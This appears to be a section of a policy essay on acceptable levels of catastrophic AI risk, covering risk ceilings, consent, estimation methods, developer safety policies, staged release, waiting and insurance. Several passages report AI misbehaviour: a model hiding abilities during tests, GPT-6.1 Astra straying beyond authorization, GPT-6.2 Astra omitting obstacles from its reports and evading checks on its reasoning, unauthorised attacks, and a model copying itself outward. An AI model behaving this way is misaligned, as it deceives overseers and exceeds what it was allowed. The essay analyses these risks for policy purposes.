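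British nuclear regulators use two limits as a compromise. They treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which takes costs into account. A similar rule for catastrophes would need much lower limits, but it would reduce the harm from setting any one of them badly.

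### How much evidence a large risk requires

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argued that people who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who take it seriously, but he did not claim that a catastrophe was likely.

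The risk needed to justify studying a project is far lower than the risk needed to justify stopping it. Suppose a $1 million study would reveal whether the $10 release would kill everyone. Since the catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion, the study is worth paying for if the risk is above about 1 in 8 billion. Refusing the release is worthwhile only above its break-even risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 80,000 times higher. People who disagree about whether to stop a project may therefore agree that it needs study.

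Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. With 8 billion people exposed, a risk of 1 in 10 million means 800 expected deaths. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, so Price's principle implies a much lower limit for AI. He also does not say whether the limit applies to one release, one year or AI as a whole.

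Organisations that want to go ahead may also underestimate the risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would have allowed the launch if NASA had used the managers' figure, but not if it had used the engineers'.

### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

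Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the car over an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The essay then discusses OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, which was still to come when Häggström wrote in August 2025.

A 1-in-a-million chance that the release kills everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but does not think it settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. Some estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that even a risk of 1 in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street probably has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe through some unlikely chain of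 events.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He set his own at 2 per cent because he thought AI might help humanity survive other dangers. With 8 billion people, a 2 per cent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well above 10 per cent.

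Aaronson's 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. With 35 independent releases at 2 per cent each, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98³⁵, or 49 per cent. The table also includes the earlier example of a limit of 1 per cent a month for each company.

| Ceiling | What it applies to | Total risk |
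|---|---|---|
| 2% | All 35 releases together | 2% |
| 2% | Each of 35 releases | 51% |
| 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700 | Each of 35 releases | 2% |
| 1% a month | One company for a year | 11% |
| 1% a month | Five companies for a year | 45% |

These totals assume that the risks are independent. If there were a 2 per cent chance that all 35 models shared the same fatal flaw, and they were otherwise safe, the total risk would be only 2 per cent. Surviving the first release would then show that the rest were safe. But each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so surviving past releases is weak evidence that the next one is safe. A regulator does not have to settle whether the risks are independent if it sets a ceiling for the total risk over a period and divides it among the companies.

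### Consent

Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent, which lets each patient refuse, can work for technologies that affect everyone. If each of 8 billion people had a veto, no such project could go ahead, and without a veto some people would bear the risk against their will. He calls instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says no country has held such an election.

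A majority vote would still expose many people to more risk than they want. Suppose the highest risks that five voters would accept are 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent. A ceiling of 0.1 per cent would beat any other in a vote, although two of the five consider it too high. Averaging their limits would give 1.2 per cent, mostly because of the voter who would accept 5 per cent. An American election would also leave out about 96 per cent of the people exposed.

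A delay can lack consent too, since nobody has asked the people whom better AI might help to cure.

### How people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so developers test what their models can do. Häggström gives three reasons not to rely on these tests. The tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, a capable model might hide its abilities during testing, and a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before the tests are finished. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that a test of ability does not measure risk, which also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well others can defend themselves.

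Some researchers turn test results into probabilities by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the chance of each. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, which is also the break-even for the $10 release. If every estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410. That range is too wide to determine whether the release passes, though the model can still show which safeguard would help most.

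Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose combining scenario-writing with insurance underwriting, the work of pricing risks:

1. One team writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe, including points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The organisers multiply the two figures, add the result to those for earlier scenarios and for events that have really happened, and publish the total.
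4. The first team writes a new scenario, and the process begins again.

Suppose the underwriters give one scenario a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $500 billion, and another a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $10 trillion. The expected losses are $500 million and $1 billion a year, or $1.5 billion in total. An analyst who looked only at past events would miss all of it. Because the underwriters do not write the scenarios, they can give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

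The model for this process is an American government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack, but not its probability. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the loss is clear and the probability is hard to estimate, so the exercise offers little help with the probability needed to set a ceiling.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that, if the underwriters are right on average, analysts who skip the process underestimate the danger. They acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened, and that the total leaves out events nobody has imagined. They do not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

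*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to public goods and to harms that are difficult to measure. This judgement comes from a general standard on risk assessment, not from a test on AI decisions. A limit on probability has some of the same weakness, because someone must still judge whether the risk is below the limit.

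The paper also mentions robust decision making, which compares options across many possible futures instead of averaging over them. The next table applies a simple version to the $10 release. It includes the earlier example's safety work, which costs $3 per person and removes three-quarters of the risk.

| Option | Net benefit per person if the risk is 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
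|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $9 | $0 | −$90 |
| Release after safety work | $6.75 | $4.50 | −$18 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Doing the safety work first is clearly better than releasing now, because it costs at most $2.25 more in the safest case and saves $72 in the most dangerous one. Choosing between safety work and refusal is harder. One rule is to pick the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. Refusal falls short by at most $9 and safety work by at most $18, so refusal is the better choice under this rule. But if the highest risk worth considering is 1 in 20,000, safety work falls short by at most $5.50 and becomes the better choice. The rule doesn't require a single probability, but the appraiser still has to decide which probabilities are worth considering.

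### What developers and the law use

Most frontier developers rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a response. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. Under some companies' policies, a model that crosses a threshold should not be released, while others require added safeguards first. These thresholds are defined by what a model can do, not by how likely a catastrophe is.

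In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues proposed basing capability thresholds on explicit levels of risk, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. Developers have made little progress towards this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover what companies had written, which may differ from what they do.

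Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge is therefore weakest in a close race, because if two companies with the same rule were level, neither would have to pause.

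OpenAI's policy has a High and a Critical level for dangerous abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with restricted access to its full cyber abilities. The policy therefore allows the release of a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

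The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to setting a limit. Developers who sign it must compare each serious risk with criteria for acceptable risk, and leave a safety margin for flawed tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. For example, if an appraiser thinks an estimate could be ten times too low, the estimate must be no higher than 1 in a million to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. But the code lets developers express a risk as a probability, a position on a chart or a word such as "moderate", so two companies could both comply while accepting very different chances of catastrophe.

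California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, according to Stelling and colleagues. A fine of $1 million is 0.02 per cent of the $5 billion that the company in the earlier example earned from its release. The law also gives a company some reason to promise less, since it is fined for breaking its own policy.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could reveal whether a company follows its own rules, but they do not set a limit on how much risk those rules may allow.

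| Rule | What it requires | How it treats shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in general | A response when a model reaches some level of ability | Ability sometimes capped, probability left to judgement |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | A pause only in some conditions, including a significant lead | Left to judgement |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Stronger safeguards | Left to judgement once safeguards are in place |
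| EU code of practice | Acceptance criteria with a safety margin | Capped, though not necessarily by a probability |
| California's law | Compliance with the developer's own policy | Left to the developer, with fines for breaking its policy |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Left to judgement |

None of these rules puts a price on the risk to everyone exposed, but an appraiser can work out what a decision implies about that risk. A developer that defends the $10 release as good for the world is implicitly claiming that the release has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Regulators can ask for evidence for that claim even where the law sets no limit on the risk.

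## Reduce the shared exposure by staging, waiting and insuring

A developer or government that is unsure about a shared risk can wait for better evidence, give a few people access first, or require insurance, rather than approve or refuse the project outright. Waiting can show whether the danger is real. Limited access can confine some kinds of harm to the first users, so that everyone else can help them. Insurance moves money from some people to others, and it makes a disaster less likely only if its price changes what people do beforehand.

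### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave the standard argument for delay in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*. A government that clears a forest cannot get it back, but one that keeps the forest can still clear it later. If the government expects to learn more about the forest's value, keeping it has an extra value, because the government can act on what it learns only if the forest is still standing. Economists call this extra value the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best decision the government could commit to today.

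The same reasoning can justify postponing a release that passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose the $10 release has a 0.6 in 100,000 chance of a hidden flaw that would kill everyone. At $1 million a life, the expected harm is $6 per person, so releasing now is worth $4 per person on average. Waiting a year would lose $2 of the benefit, but the developer would learn from research whether the flaw exists, then cancel a flawed model or release a sound one. Waiting is therefore worth almost exactly $8 per person. The quasi-option value is $4 per person, or $32 billion for the world.

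The result changes if the research is less informative or the harm is easier to undo.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research will certainly find any flaw | $4 | $8 | Wait |
| Research has a 1-in-3 chance of finding a flaw | $4 | $4 | Tie |
| No research | $4 | $2 | Release |
| Research will find any flaw, and withdrawing the model then would prevent 90% of the harm | $9.40 | $8 | Release |

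When the harm is irreversible, waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm, multiplied by the chance that research would find an existing flaw, exceeds the benefit lost through delay. Here the developer only learns more about an unchanged model, whereas in the earlier example of safety work each year of waiting made the model safer.

This argument compares averages, so it applies even to someone who does not mind risk. Spreading a project's cost over more taxpayers therefore does not remove the value of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this value cannot exceed the value of the information. In the example, learning the answer today would be worth $6 per person, and waiting a year for it is worth $4.

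The OECD warns that delay achieves nothing if no further information is coming, and that it can also do harm. A government that waits for better climate science may avoid spending money on measures that prove unnecessary, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime.

Few studies have measured quasi-option value. The OECD describes one on Costa Rican forests, where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more for a year was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement. An appraiser has to estimate quasi-option value separately for each decision.

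### When gradual adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this argument to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose output grows faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. The longer no disaster appears, the less likely people think one is.
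- Damage occurs only in sectors that use the new technology, and grows with its capabilities.
- When disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.
- People care only about averages and discount the future faster than the new technology grows.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. If both technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is:

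N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)]

N and O are yearly output with the new and old technologies, h and g are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The current belief that a disaster is coming is μ, the yearly rate at which a coming disaster would appear is λ, and the chance of being unable to switch back is η. The damage, as a multiple of the new technology's output, is δ.

In their main example, the belief starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear, and half the adopting sectors could not switch back. The yearly chance that disaster strikes and traps a sector is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 2.6 per cent with the new one.

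A sector where the damage would be twice the output loses about 121 years' output if it is trapped. The expected loss is about 0.6 of a year's output for each year of use. At first the two technologies produce the same amount, so adoption would bring no gain to offset it. After about 29 years without a disaster, the belief has fallen to about 5.5 per cent and the new technology produces 19 per cent more, so the sector should adopt it. When damages range from one to five times output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

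If a new technology could do damage greater than its output, faster growth in the technology makes the best adoption path slower. At 3.8 per cent growth a year, that path takes almost 60 years to reach full adoption. Adoption slows because a more capable technology would do more damage if it went wrong, and because rapid growth makes distant output so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. When damages are smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

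Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. Suppose the damage in a sector would be four times its output, and its companies would bear only half of it. By the condition above, they would adopt the technology after about 29 years, although society would prefer them to wait about 40. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this. If officials cannot set a different tax for each sector, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

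These dates are illustrations, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs to show how the model works. Two of their assumptions also make the model less useful for studying a catastrophe. They assume that each sector's damage stays within that sector, so using the technology in a tenth of the economy exposes only a tenth of it, but an engineered virus would spread to other sectors. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If the danger can be discovered only through use, a government that allows no use will learn nothing about it.

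### Learning by use, and rivals who may not wait

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning about a technology both by using it more widely, which risks irreversible harm, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. A company in the model may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is.

They recommend that the regulator cap how far the company may expand the technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The cap restrains a company that ignores the danger but still lets one that privately learns bad news go more slowly, which can only help. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the company learns. The regulator also has no reason to abandon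 the cap later, so it does not need to commit to it in advance.

The model includes only one developer, so it leaves out the common objection that if one developer waits, rivals will go ahead. Suppose a rival's model has twice the risk of the first developer's, or 1.2 in 100,000. If the rival released it, the world would lose $2 per person on average. Suppose also that releasing first would keep the rival's model off the market. The first developer should then wait only if the rival is less than 40 per cent likely to go ahead.

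This objection works only if going first stops the rival. If the rival would release its model anyway, releasing another one adds to the chance of disaster and brings less new benefit. A cap that covers every company would avoid the problem, but a national regulator cannot impose one on companies abroad.

### What limited access can contain

Suppose a model has a fault that will cost each user $100. If a billion people receive the model at once, the loss is $100 billion. If 1 per cent receive it first and the developer then fixes the fault, the loss is $1 billion. The developer could compensate those users by charging each of the billion customers $1. Staging has turned a loss that grows with the number of users into a fixed sum that people can share.

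Staging works when the harm stays with the first users, becomes visible before access widens, and can be reversed. Many serious harms don't meet all three conditions.

| Harm | Example | What limited access achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Local, visible and reversible | Wrong entries in company accounts | Keeps the loss small while the developer fixes the fault |
| Misuse that affects everyone | A user designs a deadly virus | Leaves fewer possible attackers, but the same harm if one succeeds |
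| Escape | A model copies itself to outside computers | Little, because one copy may be enough |
| Harm that appears only at scale | Every bank's software fails on the same day | Nothing, because the early stages look safe |
| Delayed harm | Students slowly lose a skill | Little, unless the first stage lasts long enough |

Limiting access can greatly reduce the chance of misuse. If one person in 100 million would use a model to release a virus, a billion users would include about ten such people, while a group of 10,000 would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of including one. Identity checks could lower that chance further. But a virus that was released would still endanger everyone exposed to it, including people who have never used the model.

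A trial without serious incidents also provides little evidence about rare events. If 10,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 incidents per 10,000 users a month. Among 100 million users, there could still be up to about 30,000 incidents a month. No trial of this kind could show that the chance of extinction is below 1 in 100,000.

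### What OpenAI staged and what it delayed

OpenAI used both staging and waiting when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September 2026 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that all paying ChatGPT users would get the model "over the coming days". A stage that lasts only days can reveal faults that appear at once, but it leaves little time to notice or act on slow or rare harm.

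The restriction on the model's full cyber abilities lasted longer. Giving defenders these abilities first can protect people who never use the model, because fixing a flaw in shared software fixes it for everyone. On the day of the launch, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the European Union's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models.

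In November OpenAI offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers who test systems by attacking them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports extra identity checks and monitoring, and at least 81 new flaws found in the Firefox browser and since repaired. It also reports security researchers' complaint that limits on the programme's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use openly available models with the safeguards removed. Restricting access therefore helps only while attackers lack comparable models. OpenAI has since extended GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service.

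Meanwhile, OpenAI gave a much larger group access to similar abilities. By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, to most paying users and to developers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, and the public's safety depends on them because so many people can now use the model.

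OpenAI chose to wait in late September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model attacks targets without permission, the preceding version, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for an earlier model without its usual safeguards. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

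OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after a delay of nearly two months. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

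These results make staging and waiting less valuable. Both depend on early observations predicting later behaviour, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. The report compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the version OpenAI held back, so it does not show how much the delay improved the model. Customers lost little by waiting two months, so even a modest gain in safety could have justified the delay.

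Limits on public access also do not reduce harm during training. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That reduces exposure before any customer uses the systems. Bloomberg also describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely, although both have said it would make sense to pace development. The new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

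### What insurance can and cannot share

Insurers can pool independent losses, but not a loss that strikes most policyholders at once. Chichilnisky and Heal distinguished between uncertainty about who will suffer a loss and uncertainty about how many people will. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu, 1996) showed that people need a different kind of contract for each.

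Suppose an illness costs each patient $10,000 and strikes 10 per cent of a town in a mild year and 30 per cent in a severe one. With mutual insurance, everyone pays the same amount whether or not they fall ill, which is $1,000 in a mild year and $3,000 in a severe one. To remove the $2,000 difference between mild and severe years, residents need a second kind of contract, which pays a fixed sum if the year is severe. For 100 households that are each either sick or well, this takes 202 contracts of the two kinds combined. A separate contract for every possible combination of sick and healthy households would take more than 10³⁰.

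A neighbouring town that expects no epidemic could sell the second kind of contract, but nobody could if the epidemic took the same amount from everyone. Shavell, in *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, makes the same point about a flood that affects a whole economy. Even if people could make any contract at no cost, the best one would provide no cover.

A government can still help after such a loss by moving money from public services to private spending. Suppose each person has $50,000 and people prefer to divide it into $40,000 of private spending and $10,000 of public services. A disaster then costs each person $20,000. If public spending stays the same, each person has only $20,000 left for private spending. Cutting public services to $6,000 per person and giving people the savings would raise that to $24,000. With a relative risk aversion of 1, this change is worth about as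 much as an extra $1,300 per person.

The government has not made the country any richer, since the total is still $30,000 a head. Shavell's argument also depends on the government having public spending to cut. It leaves out the danger that people who expect relief will take more risks, which he describes as a serious problem that relief policies must account for.

### Making the company count the loss

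Liability law, compulsory insurance and a state backstop differ in how much of the cost of a possible disaster they lead a company to take into account. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion but leave most people alive. The expected harm is $2 billion a year.

The next table assumes that the company must pay for all the harm it causes until its money runs out, that insurers can pay their claims in full, and that every premium equals the expected payout. Under a backstop, the state pays for any harm above $500 billion.

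| Rule | Yearly cost to the company | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100 million | 5% |
| Liability and compulsory cover of $500 billion | $600 million | 30% |
| The same cover with a free state backstop | $500 million | 25% |
| The same cover with a backstop that charges a full premium | $2 billion | 100% |

Liability alone has little effect because the company can lose no more than it owns. Compulsory insurance makes it pay in advance for harm it could never afford to compensate. A free state backstop would help the victims but give the company less reason to be careful, since the state would pay claims that would otherwise have bankrupted the company.

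Even the last rule changes behaviour only if the premium depends on each company's risk. A company that halves the danger should save $1 billion a year, but if the insurer charges every developer the same rate, safety work won't lower its premium. The insurer providing compulsory cover also needs enough capital. An insurer that promises $500 billion but owns $50 billion can lose only a tenth of what it has promised, so it may charge too little.

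The backstop spreads the loss through taxes. Paying $1.5 trillion would cost 100 million taxpayers $15,000 each, just after a disaster that may have cut their incomes.

### When nobody is left to collect

Compensation has no value after extinction, because nobody is left to pay or be paid. In smaller disasters, it is still a poor substitute for the lives lost. Shavell notes that people do not want insurance against a loss that makes them worse off without changing how much they value money.

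A private insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so competing insurers could sell this cover for almost nothing, and the low price would not reflect the danger. The premium can influence a developer only if a government sets it, which makes it a tax on risk.

At a risk of 0.5 in 100,000, the $10 release has an expected harm of $40 billion. A government could make the developer bear all of that harm by charging it $40 billion. But the developer in the earlier example earns only $5 billion of the release's $80 billion in benefits. It would refuse to pay, and the world would lose an expected net benefit of $40 billion.

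The government could instead charge a sixteenth of the expected harm, to match the developer's sixteenth of the benefit. The charge would then be $2.5 billion, and the developer would go ahead. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, where the world breaks even, the charge would be $5 billion. That equals the developer's earnings, so the developer would make the same choice as the world. However, halving that risk would save the developer only $2.5 billion, although it would be worth $40 billion to the world as a whole. A government that used the smaller charge would need separate rules to require safety work.

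Either charge depends on an estimate of the risk, which may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Smaller incidents are easier to price. When a model breaks into a system, investigators can establish what happened, courts can award damages, and insurers can raise the developer's premium for the following year. This gives the developer a reason to fix the fault while the damages are still small enough for it to pay. Fixing such faults reduces the risk of extinction only to the extent that they could also cause it.
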